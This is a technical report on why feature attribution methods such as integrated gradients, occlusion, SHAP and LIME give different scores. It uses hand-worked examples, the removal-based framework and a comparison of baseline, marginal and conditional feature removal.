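# When feature attribution methods agree and why they diverge: the formal frameworks

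## Attribution methods, baselines and what counts as disagreement

Feature attribution is a family of machine learning techniques for explaining single predictions. Given a trained model and one input, an attribution method assigns each input feature a number, called an attribution score, for its part in the prediction. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the entries on a loan application, and users usually see the scores as a heat map or a bar chart. Researchers published most of the popular methods in the mid-2010s, working from starting points as different as calculus, cooperative game theory, regression and the layer-by-layer arithmetic of neural networks.

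Two attribution methods applied to the same prediction often give different scores. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use such tools, and 21 had run into such conflicts at work.

### Baselines, masks and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution for a model f at an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) as a list of n numbers, computed relative to a baseline input x′ that represents the absence of the features. For a classifier, f is the score of one chosen class. They justify the baseline by arguing that people assign blame to a cause by imagining its absence and comparing outcomes. A model usually can't leave a feature out of its input. For example, every pixel in an image must have some value, so the analyst has to choose values that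 stand for absence.

The usual baseline for images is a black picture. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, also work with DNA, where none of the four letters represents missing input. For DNA they use the expected background frequency of each letter as the baseline, or average the scores over several baselines made by shuffling the sequence. They advise choosing a baseline by deciding what one wants to measure differences against, which is sensible but leaves the choice to the analyst.

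A mask is a string of zeros and ones, one digit per feature, where 1 means the feature keeps its value and 0 means the analyst removes it. With input (1, 2) and baseline (0, 0), the mask 10 produces the altered input (1, 0). The simplest way to remove a feature, though not the only one, is to replace its value with the baseline value.

Many methods aim for completeness, the property that the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the prediction minus the baseline prediction. Shrikumar and colleagues call this property "summation-to-delta", game theorists call it "efficiency", and Lundberg and Lee (2017) call it "local accuracy" in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to a score's size and sign, so a score of 0.3 means that the feature contributes 0.3 to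 the output difference. But completeness fixes only the total, and with two or more features there are infinitely many ways to split it.

The split of a model's output among its features is hardest to settle when the features interact. An interaction is the part of the output that depends on several features jointly and not on any of them alone. The function 3x₁ + 5x₂ has no interaction, and nobody disputes what each feature contributes. In x₁·x₂, measured from a baseline of zero, the whole output is interaction, because changing only one feature leaves the output at zero.

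### The methods

The simplest score is the **gradient**, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes with feature i. It needs no baseline. Its well-known weakness is saturation, which Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although going from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1.

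**Gradient times input** is xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, or (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ when the baseline is not zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, trace it to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), as a way to sharpen heat maps. A better justification is that in a linear model with weights wᵢ and a zero baseline, wᵢxᵢ is exactly what feature i adds to the output. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out a drawback of the multiplication. If black is coded as 0, the method never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. Multiplying by the input also doesn't help with saturation, because when the gradient is zero the product is zero too.

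**Integrated gradients**, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the saturated example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 1/2. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. Completeness holds in general by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

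**Occlusion** scores a feature by the change in output when that feature alone is set to its baseline value, f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ). It doesn't use derivatives. On images, analysts often cover a patch of pixels at a time, and Ancona and colleagues show that the heat map then depends heavily on patch size. In their example, only the larger patches produce a heat map that highlights the main subject of the picture.

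The **Shapley value** comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are kept; v is the value function. Add the features one at a time, note how much the output moves when feature i arrives, and average over all possible orders of arrival:

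φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. Computing Shapley values exactly requires v for all 2ⁿ sets, so most software estimates them by sampling. **SHAP** is Lundberg and Lee's name for Shapley values with the value function v(S) = E[f(z) | z_S = x_S], the model's expected output given the values of the kept features. They also gave several estimation methods, which often replace the conditional expectation with something easier to compute. The worked example below instead computes Shapley values from a single fixed baseline.

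**LIME**, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treats explanation as curve fitting. It draws many masks z, runs the model on the corresponding altered inputs, and fits a simple surrogate g, usually linear, to the results. The fit minimises

Σ over masks z of π(z) · [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) denotes the model's output under the mask. The weight π(z) shrinks as the altered input moves away from the original, and the penalty Ω keeps the surrogate simple, for instance by allowing only K features a nonzero coefficient. The surrogate's coefficients are the attribution scores. The weighted altered inputs form the neighbourhood over which LIME probes the model.

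**SmoothGrad** averages the gradient over m noisy copies of the input, (1/m) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues proposed it after noticing that an image network's partial derivatives can differ sharply between two images that look the same to people. Judging by eye, they found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range and about 50 copies worked well.

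Two further methods work inside a neural network. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation. One form of it, **Epsilon-LRP**, passes the output score back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their weighted activations. A small constant ε keeps the denominators away from zero. **DeepLIFT**, by Shrikumar and colleagues, passes back the difference between the output on the input and the output on the baseline. At each nonlinearity, its Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the ratio of output change to input change.

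### One function worked by hand

For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁²·x₂, the prediction is 2 at the input (1, 2) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so there are 2 units of output to account for.

The partial derivatives are 2x₁x₂ and x₁², so the gradient at (1, 2) is (4, 1). Multiplying by the feature values gives (4, 2) for gradient times input.

For integrated gradients, the points on the straight line are (α, 2α), with α running from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 4α², which averages 4/3, and x₁ changes by 1. The derivative with respect to x₂ is α², which averages 1/3, and x₂ changes by 2. Multiplying each average by the change in its input gives the scores (4/3, 2/3).

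Occlusion and the Shapley value use only the outputs at the four masked inputs: f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 0, f(0, 2) = 0 and f(1, 2) = 2. The output stays at 0 until the second feature is added, which raises it to 2. Each feature comes second in one of the two possible orders, so averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of (1, 1). Removing either feature from the full input lowers the output from 2 to 0, so occlusion gives (2, 2).

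| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Only integrated gradients and the Shapley value satisfy completeness here. Occlusion's total is too high because it credits the joint contribution in full to both features. Gradient times input sums to three times the prediction because x₁²·x₂ is a product of three factors, and for any such product this method counts the output once per factor. The gradient's total of 5 has no meaning, since it adds a rate per unit of x₁ to a rate per unit of x₂.

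SmoothGrad and LIME have no single row because their scores depend on adjustable settings. SmoothGrad's expected scores are (4, 1 + σ²). For LIME, suppose the surrogate has an intercept and no sparsity penalty, and that each removed feature multiplies a mask's weight by some a between 0 and 1. Both features then score 2/(1 + a). With all masks weighted equally (a = 1), LIME reproduces the Shapley values of 1 and 1. As a approaches zero, so that only the masks nearest the full input count, its scores approach occlusion's 2 and 2. Epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT have no row either, because their scores depend on how a network implements the function and not only on the formula.

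### Four things called disagreement

The five rows of the table differ, but "differ" covers several situations, and they do not all matter equally.

The plainest kind of disagreement is a difference in numbers. Practitioners mostly ignore it. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said that raw values from different methods are not comparable, because LIME returns regression coefficients while SHAP returns shares of a predicted probability. This is a sound rule of thumb, but it is too broad. Given the same baseline, integrated gradients and the Shapley value both divide the same 2 units of output among the features, so when one gives x₁ 4/3 and the other gives it 1, the difference needs an explanation.

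A difference in rankings worries people more, and it can occur even when the model is linear and fully known. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, capital in ten years is 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are investments of 100,000 and 1,000 dollars. The gradient, (1.05, 10), ranks the second investment far above the first, which is the useful ranking for deciding where to invest the next dollar. Gradient times input, (105,000, 10,000), ranks the first far above the second because it measures how much of the capital came from each investment.

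Rankings can also differ more mildly, when one method ranks one feature above another and a second method ties them. In the table, the Shapley value and occlusion tie x₁ with x₂, while the other three methods rank x₁ higher. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a starker case, min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues were arguing for integrated gradients, but they conceded that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

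Krishna and colleagues turned what their interviewees said about rankings into metrics. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share. Rank agreement also requires the shared features to hold the same positions. For a set of features that the user picks, they also compute the rank correlation between the two explanations and the fraction of feature pairs that both put in the same order. One of their experiments had seven features and used k = 5. Any two top-five lists then share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6 even if the methods conflict badly.

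The third kind is a mismatch in sign, which 19 of the 25 interviewees counted as disagreement. One recalled two explanations of the same loan denial, one showing bankruptcy contributing positively to the denial and the other negatively. Such a mismatch may sometimes be a contradiction, but both signs can also be correct. Consider x₁²·x₂ again, now at (−1, 2), where the prediction is still 2. The gradient with respect to x₁ is −4, while gradient times input is +4 and integrated gradients +4/3. Both signs are correct because increasing x₁ slightly from −1 lowers the output, while having x₁ at −1 instead of 0 raises it. Krishna and colleagues' remaining two metrics, sign agreement and signed rank agreement, would still record a conflict here. Some heat maps avoid the issue by showing absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection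 of photographs, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign.

The last kind concerns scales and units, and it is the easiest to mistake for a more fundamental disagreement. A gradient is output per unit of input, so its size changes with the unit. A model that reads temperature in Fahrenheit has a gradient 1.8 times smaller than the same model rewritten for Celsius. Integrated gradients gives the same result on both scales, provided the analyst converts the baseline too. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) illustrates this property, called affine scale invariance, with the same two scales. Gradient times input can go wrong in a subtler way, because it implicitly uses zero as the baseline, and zero is a different temperature on each scale. Suppose a model takes a temperature in Celsius and outputs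 it unchanged. At 20 °C, its gradient is 1 and the score is 20. If the model is rewritten to accept Fahrenheit, the input becomes 68, the gradient 1/1.8 and the score 37.8, even though the prediction is still 20. Multiplying the gradient by the distance from an explicit baseline (0 °C, or 32 °F) restores the score to 20.

### Different methods or different models

Everything so far compares different methods on the same model. Two papers from 2026 instead apply the same method to different models, and their findings are easy to confuse with those above.

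*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) applies SHAP to pairs of models that give the same yes-or-no labels on the data at hand. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons, 35.4 per cent of such pairs had a rank correlation below 0.5 between their SHAP scores. Models of the same type mostly agreed with each other, but tree-based and linear models often did not. In the paper's opening illustration, two models both rate a defendant high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age. SHAP scores can differ even when the labels match because the models' underlying functions can still be very different. In a linear model, under the usual assumption of independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the feature's distance from its mean, regardless of the other features' values. A tree can represent a product of two features,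 and each one's SHAP value then depends on both.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study global feature rankings, which are based on scores averaged over many predictions. They prove that when features are collinear, meaning so correlated that a model can use one in place of another, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete all at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores sum to the prediction. If two features are interchangeable, equally good training runs can produce one model that relies on the first and another that relies on the second. A faithful ranking must therefore change between the models, and keeping it fixed means misrepresenting one of them or declaring a tie. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent showed this instability. They propose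 averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models and accepting the ties.

An organisation that must give a customer reasons for a refusal should worry about both results. But neither explains why integrated gradients and occlusion differ on an explicit function such as x₁²·x₂, where there is only one model and no training. From here on, this report covers disagreement between methods on a single model.

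Two networks can be wired differently and still compute exactly the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution method should always give such networks the same scores, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Gradients, integrated gradients, and occlusion and Shapley values computed from a fixed baseline all meet it, because they depend only on the function the network computes. Epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT do not meet it in general.

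### The choice behind a difference

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace differences between methods to five choices that users rarely see: the value function, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing scores back through a network. They use the function x₁·x₂ to show how the baseline affects attributions, and the running example behaves the same way.

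If the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) while the model and the prediction stay the same, the methods no longer disagree. Feature x₁ already has its baseline value, so only x₂ changes, and the function is a straight line in x₂. Integrated gradients, the Shapley value, occlusion, and the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline therefore all return (0, 2).

With (0, 2), only x₁ changes. The first three methods agree again, on (2, 0), but the gradient times the distance gives (4, 0), because the curve x₁² is steeper at its end than on average. There is no interaction to divide when only one feature changes, so the remaining disagreement comes from where on the curve each method measures the slope. The disagreements in the five-row table therefore had at least two separate causes. The formal frameworks try to separate such causes for any model by identifying which hidden choice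 makes two methods differ.

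## Attribution by removing features

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP have different origins, but all three involve altering the input, rerunning the model and recording how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses this shared procedure as the basis for a framework covering 26 existing methods, not counting minor variations. Eight of them return a short list of influential features instead of scores, and several explain a model's accuracy over a whole dataset instead of one prediction. Designing such a method requires choosing how to remove features, which model behaviour to explain, and how to summarise each feature's influence. These choices are independent, so any combination defines a method.

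### From a model to a value function

The removal operation can replace a feature with a fixed value such as zero, a value drawn from the data, or a value drawn conditional on the kept features. Covert and colleagues also require that the result depend only on the kept features, not on the removed features' original values.

Some popular techniques fail this test. Blurring a photograph of a mountain, for example, can leave the mountain recognizable. For tabular data, LIME replaces a removed category with a draw from the other categories, so "removing" a yes/no feature always flips it. The score then measures the effect of switching the answer, which can differ a lot from the effect of not knowing it.

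The behaviour to explain is usually the model's prediction, but it can also be the prediction's accuracy. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a 90 per cent chance of default, and the applicant repays. A feature that raised the estimate has a positive score if the analyst explains the prediction, but a negative score if the analyst explains accuracy, because it made the prediction worse.

The removal operation and the model behaviour being explained determine the value function v(S), which can measure either the prediction or accuracy. For example, if v(S) is the prediction of the model x₁²·x₂ at the input (1, 2), and removed features are set to zero, then v(S) is 2 when S contains both features and 0 for the other three sets.

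The summary uses only these entries. The simpler function x₁·x₂ has the same four entries at this input, so any summary gives the two functions identical scores. Gradient-based methods can give them different scores because their derivatives differ. For x₁·x₂, gradient times input gives (2, 2) and integrated gradients gives (1, 1), compared with (4, 2) and (4/3, 2/3) for the original function. The removal framework does not cover these two methods, epsilon-LRP, or DeepLIFT.

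Here is where six methods fall in the scheme:

| Method | Removal operation | Behaviour explained | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set to zero | Prediction | Remove one feature |
| PredDiff | Draw conditioned on kept features | Prediction | Remove one feature |
| RISE | Set to zero | Prediction | Mean output when the feature is kept |
| LIME (images) | Set to a default, such as grey | Prediction | Weighted linear fit |
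| SHAP | Draw from the data, conditioned or not | Prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Draw from the data | Error over a dataset | Remove one feature |

PredDiff (Prediction Difference Analysis) fills in missing pixels using the pixels around them. RISE shows the model many random parts of an image and averages the outputs. A permutation test shuffles one feature's values across a dataset and measures how much the model's accuracy drops.

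In these terms, occlusion and PredDiff differ only in their removal operation, and occlusion and RISE only in their summary. Occlusion and SHAP differ in both, so a user who finds that they disagree can't tell from the scores which difference is responsible. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three choices and reserves the word "disagreement" for explanations of the same model behaviour. This seems right, because a feature's effect on one prediction and its effect on accuracy over a dataset are separate facts, and the numbers can differ without conflict.

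### Four summaries of one value function

Occlusion uses the remove-one summary, v(N) − v(N without i), where N is the full set of features. The reverse adds feature i alone to an input with everything removed, which gives v({i}) − v(∅). The Shapley value averages the feature's marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be added. The analyst can also fit a linear surrogate to the value function, as LIME does, and use its coefficients as scores. The surrogate here has an intercept and no sparsity penalty, and the fit includes every mask, with weight π(S) for the mask that keeps the set S. If all masks have equal weight, each coefficient is the mean output over masks that keep the feature minus the mean output over masks that remove it.

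The model x₁·x₂·x₃, at the input (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, outputs 1 if all three features are present and 0 otherwise. Removing any one feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each feature's remove-one score is 1. Adding one feature to nothing leaves the output at 0, so each add-one score is 0. When features are added one at a time, the output rises only with the last one, and each feature is last in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. In the uniform linear fit, a feature's score is the mean output over the four masks that keep it minus the mean over the four that remove it. One of the masks that keep it produces a 1 and all the others produce 0, so the score is 1/4.

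Now change the model so that any one feature is enough to produce a 1. The same arithmetic gives the right-hand column below.

| Summary | Each feature's score if all three are needed | Each feature's score if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Uniform linear fit | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Add one | 0 | 1 |

These numbers are all correct, and they all come from the same model, removal operation and value function. The remove-one score measures the feature's effect when all the other features are present, and the add-one score measures its effect when none of them are. The Shapley value is the feature's share of the total. The uniform fit gives the feature's average effect when each of the other features is equally likely to be kept or removed.

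The Shapley value and the uniform fit give the same scores for both models in the table, although one model needs every feature and the other needs any one of them. A user can tell the models apart by looking at both the remove-one and add-one scores, but a user who sees only the remove-one scores for the second model would conclude that no feature matters. Covert and colleagues warn that correlated features can likewise all score near zero when removed one at a time, even if they matter a great deal as a group.

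Herbinger and colleagues call the add-one score a pure effect, the Shapley value a partial effect and the remove-one score a full effect, according to how much of the interactions each includes. The gaps widen as more features interact. If a model requires ten features at once, the remove-one score is still 1 and the add-one score still 0, but the Shapley value falls to 1/10 and the uniform fit to 1/512. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) contains a matching result for images. When a shape covers p patches and the detector requires all of them, LIME with nearly equal weights gives each patch a score of about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹.

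### Which weights give which scores

Covert and colleagues show that a linear fit can reproduce all four summaries with the right weights π. Putting equal weight on the full input and the masks that remove a single feature, and none on the rest, gives the remove-one score. Using only the empty mask and the masks that keep a single feature gives the add-one score. LIME is therefore better understood as a template for methods like occlusion and SHAP than as a rival to them. Users who choose LIME's weights also choose how to treat interactions between features, probably without realising it.

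For the Shapley value the weights are less obvious. Lundberg and Lee give them as

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of masks that keep exactly |S| of the n features. KernelSHAP is their method for estimating Shapley values by fitting a linear model with these weights to a sample of masks. The formula divides by zero for the empty mask and the full one, so their weights are infinite. In practice this means that the surrogate must match the model exactly at both, which forces the scores to satisfy completeness. Among the other masks, the weight is largest at the two extremes. With ten features, a mask that keeps one feature, or nine, has 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. Under LIME's usual weights, by contrast, masks that keep only one feature count for little.

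In the three-feature example, completeness and symmetry alone determine the scores. The scores must add up to 1 and the features are interchangeable, so each gets 1/3. Suppose instead that the model outputs 1 when features 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise, ignoring feature 3. For n = 3, the formula gives every mask that keeps one or two features the same weight, 1/3. Minimising the error under the completeness constraint then gives scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. Doubling the weight of the masks that keep two features, under the same constraint, changes the scores to 5/9, 5/9 and −1/9, so feature 3 appears to lower the output even though the model never uses it.

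With uniform weights the fit returns the Banzhaf value, named after John Banzhaf, who studied voting power in the 1960s:

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ over sets S without i of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The Banzhaf value βᵢ averages the same marginal contributions as the Shapley value, but gives every set S the same weight. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that βᵢ is also feature i's coefficient in a linear least-squares fit to the model's outputs across all 2ⁿ masks. In the proof, each kept feature is coded as +1/2 and each removed one as −1/2. Any two features have the same code in half the masks and opposite codes in the other half, so they are uncorrelated. Least squares can therefore find each coefficient separately. The coefficient for feature i is the mean output with the feature kept minus the mean output with it removed, which equals βᵢ.

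Sources disagree about who proved this first. Liu and colleagues present the regression as new and write that Hammer and Holzman's 1992 result covers only a special class of games. Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, credit Hammer and Holzman without that restriction. Covert and colleagues also prove the result for any value function, so the result itself isn't in doubt.

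With only two features, the Shapley and Banzhaf formulas give the same values, which is why LIME with equal weights reproduced the Shapley values for x₁²·x₂. The two formulas can differ when there are three or more features.

All these scores come from linear fits, but Faigle and Grabisch prove that every score that depends linearly on the value function solves some least-squares problem. One half of their proof is almost trivial, since it uses the scores themselves as the target of the fit. We therefore learn little about a method from knowing that it is a linear fit, unless we also know what it fits and with which weights.

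### What "additive feature attribution" establishes

Lundberg and Lee had proposed an earlier and narrower unification in 2017. They defined an additive feature attribution method as one whose explanation has the form

g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ

where z is a mask and φᵢ is the score of feature i. They placed six methods in this class: LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and three earlier methods based on Shapley values. SHAP was their proposal for the best member of the class. A 2016 precursor, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, had already presented DeepLIFT and LRP as approximations of Shapley values.

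Any n numbers and a constant define a function of this form, so all four sets of scores in the three-feature example qualify. Lundberg and Lee write that the sum of the effects approximates the model's output, but the definition sets no limit on the error. The remove-one scores fit the formula even though they add up to 3 and the prediction is 1. The six methods therefore share a format for explanations, but they don't necessarily give equal scores. Lundberg and Lee themselves write that LIME and DeepLIFT "compute different feature importance values", and in their tests on decision trees, LIME's scores can differ considerably from SHAP's.

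The paper's stronger result is a theorem that only the Shapley value satisfies three requirements: completeness, a zero score for features missing from the input, and consistency. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every set of other features, its score must not fall. Lundberg and Lee conclude that the other methods in the class should be changed to bring their scores closer to Shapley values.

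The theorem holds for a fixed removal operation, so it can't show which of two analysts is right if both compute Shapley values but remove features differently. It also gives little reason to choose the Shapley value if the scores don't need to add up to the prediction. The Banzhaf value doesn't satisfy completeness, but if an analyst merges two features into one, the merged feature's score is the sum of the two original scores. In the example where all three features are needed, each feature has a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and a Shapley value of 1/3. Merging two of them leaves a two-feature model in which each feature scores 1/2 by either method. For the merged feature, that equals the sum of the two original Banzhaf values, but the original Shapley values add up to 2/3. This difference matters for images, where analysts routinely group pixels into patches. Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley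 value overall, but grant that the choice between the two properties may depend on the use.

Lundberg and Lee also tested their preference against human judgment. In one task, a patient's sickness score was 5 with fever or cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. They asked 30 people to divide the score of a patient with both symptoms, and the answers matched SHAP's much better than LIME's. Each symptom's Shapley value is 1, the average of its effect when added first (+5) and when added second (−3). The remove-one score is −3 for each symptom, and the add-one score is 5.

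These descriptions of one patient are very different, and the negative one is arguably the most informative, since losing either symptom would make the score worse. But participants were asked to assign credit for a total of 2, which encourages answers that sum to 2. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people divide a total much as Shapley did, but weak evidence that they want an explanation to divide a total.

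Lundberg and Lee show that DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values if the baseline is the average input, the features are independent and the network is linear. People use DeepLIFT on nonlinear networks, for which this argument gives no bound on the difference between DeepLIFT's attributions and SHAP values.

### The appeal to counterfactual reasoning

Covert and colleagues also defend removal by pointing to how people reason about causes. Psychologists call it a "subtractive counterfactual" when someone imagines that an event had not happened and considers whether the outcome would have changed. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill called the same kind of inference the method of difference.

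The comparison does make removal a recognisable way to investigate what caused a model's output, and it may explain why so many researchers arrived at removal independently. Covert and colleagues stress that these are causes of the model's behaviour. If removing a patient's age lowers the predicted risk of a disease, then age influenced the prediction, but ageing may or may not cause the disease.

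But Mill and the psychologists give no support to the Shapley value in particular. Mill's method compares two cases that differ in only one respect, which is the remove-one summary. That summary fails when any one feature is enough to produce the output, because each removal leaves the output unchanged and no feature gets any credit. Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. Averaging over many subtractions avoids it, but neither Mill nor the psychologists supply the weights for the average.

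Covert and colleagues look to psychology for guidance on how to remove features. According to norm theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986, people judge an event against a set of remembered and imagined alternatives. This resembles averaging a model's output over possible values of a removed feature. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that people who mentally undo an accident tend to make its surprising details more ordinary. Covert and colleagues take this as support for drawing replacement values that are plausible given the kept features.

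This is weak support because both findings describe what people tend to do, and how people assign blame for a car crash is a poor guide to how an engineer should probe a classifier. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that norm theory doesn't prescribe a distribution and that their review of the psychology is far from comprehensive. They also cite a 2020 user study in which people were less likely to understand SHAP's plots than simpler explanations, so a familiar form of reasoning doesn't guarantee a readable result.

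### Changing one choice at a time

Because the three choices are independent, Covert and colleagues could combine them freely. They implemented 80 methods, 68 of them new. In one experiment, they applied 30 combinations to a model that predicts from 12 features whether a person earns more than $50,000, and compared the scores for 256 people. Shapley values were fairly close to Banzhaf values, and about as close to the remove-one and add-one scores. These scores differed much less than the three-feature example would suggest, probably because a feature's effect in this model depends only a little on which other features are present.

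RISE's summary, the mean output when a feature is kept, differed greatly from the rest. It doesn't subtract the mean output when the feature is removed, so even irrelevant features can receive a nonzero score. If we add a fourth feature that the model ignores to the example where three are needed, RISE's summary gives it 1/8, while the other four give it 0.

The removal operation is harder to judge by experiment, because the usual tests also remove features. In the deletion test, the experimenter removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the model's error. A larger error is supposed to mean a better explanation. Covert and colleagues ran this test on 100 handwritten digits. They computed one set of Shapley values by setting removed pixels to zero. For another set, they approximated conditional removal with a second network trained to reproduce the model's predictions from partial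 images.

| Removal operation in the test | Error with scores based on zeros | Error with scores based on the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Set pixels to zero | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| Use the second network | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Use a new classifier trained on partial images | 0.7 | 3.7 |

In the first two rows, the explanation that uses the same removal operation as the test scores best. Neither explanation used the new classifier in the third row, but a classifier trained on partial images also approximates conditional removal, and Covert and colleagues caution that it favours explanations that do the same. The third test also measures how much information the pixels carry about the digit, which may not be the information that the original model uses.

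## Three meanings of a removed feature

Suppose a model predicts heart disease from height and weight, and an analyst wants to remove the weight of a patient who is 190 cm tall. The analyst can substitute a fixed weight such as 70 kg, the weight of a random patient, or the weight of a random patient who is also 190 cm tall. These are baseline, marginal and conditional removal. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, define each by its value function. Let S be the kept features, R the removed ones, x′ the baseline and z a random input from the data:

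- Baseline removal: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R)
- Marginal removal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, z_R)]
- Conditional removal: v(S) = E[f(z) | z_S = x_S]

Many papers call marginal removal "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional removal "observational" or "on-manifold".

Marginal removal takes all the removed values from the same row of data, so they keep their usual relations with one another and lose only their relation to the kept features. Drawing each removed value from a separately chosen row is a different operation, as *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows with the model x₁·x₂. If the two features are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often, the average output with both removed is 1/2 when their values come from the same row and 1/4 when they come from separately chosen rows.

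### Credit for an unused feature

Take the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. Both features are standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with correlation r, and the baseline is the mean, (0, 0).

| Features kept | v under baseline or marginal removal | v under conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | 0 | r·x₂ |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

Only the third row differs. Given only x₂, the expected values of x₁ and the output are both r·x₂. Adding x₂ first therefore changes the value by r·x₂, and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is r·x₂/2. Feature x₁ adds x₁ when it comes first and x₁ − r·x₂ when it comes second, which averages to x₁ − r·x₂/2. Baseline and marginal removal both give Shapley values of (x₁, 0).

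With r = 0.8 and the input (1, 2), the conditional scores are (0.2, 0.8), so the second feature gets four times as much credit as the first, even though the model uses only the first.

This happens because the Shapley value includes cases where x₂ is known and x₁ is not. PredDiff also uses conditional removal, but it removes one feature from the full input. An unused feature then always scores zero because the remaining features already determine the output.

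Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of its ten features, and conditional removal gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

### When the three coincide

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that for a linear model, marginal removal is the same as baseline removal with the baseline at the mean, even if the features are correlated. If the features are independent, marginal and conditional removal are the same for every model. If the model is also multilinear, meaning it is linear in each feature when the others stay fixed, all three kinds of removal are the same, again with the baseline at the mean. For example, x₁·x₂ is multilinear, but x₁² is not.

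The average output of a linear function is its output at the average input, and the average of a product of independent features is the product of their averages. Independence also means that the kept features carry no information about the removed ones, so conditioning on the kept features has no effect. The theorem equates whole value functions, so Shapley values, Banzhaf values and every other summary of those functions are equal too.

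The condition on the model matters even with a single feature. For the model x₁² with x₁ standard normal, replacing the feature with its mean gives a score of x₁², but marginal removal gives x₁² − 1, because the average of x₁² over the data is 1. At x₁ = 1, the scores are 1 and 0.

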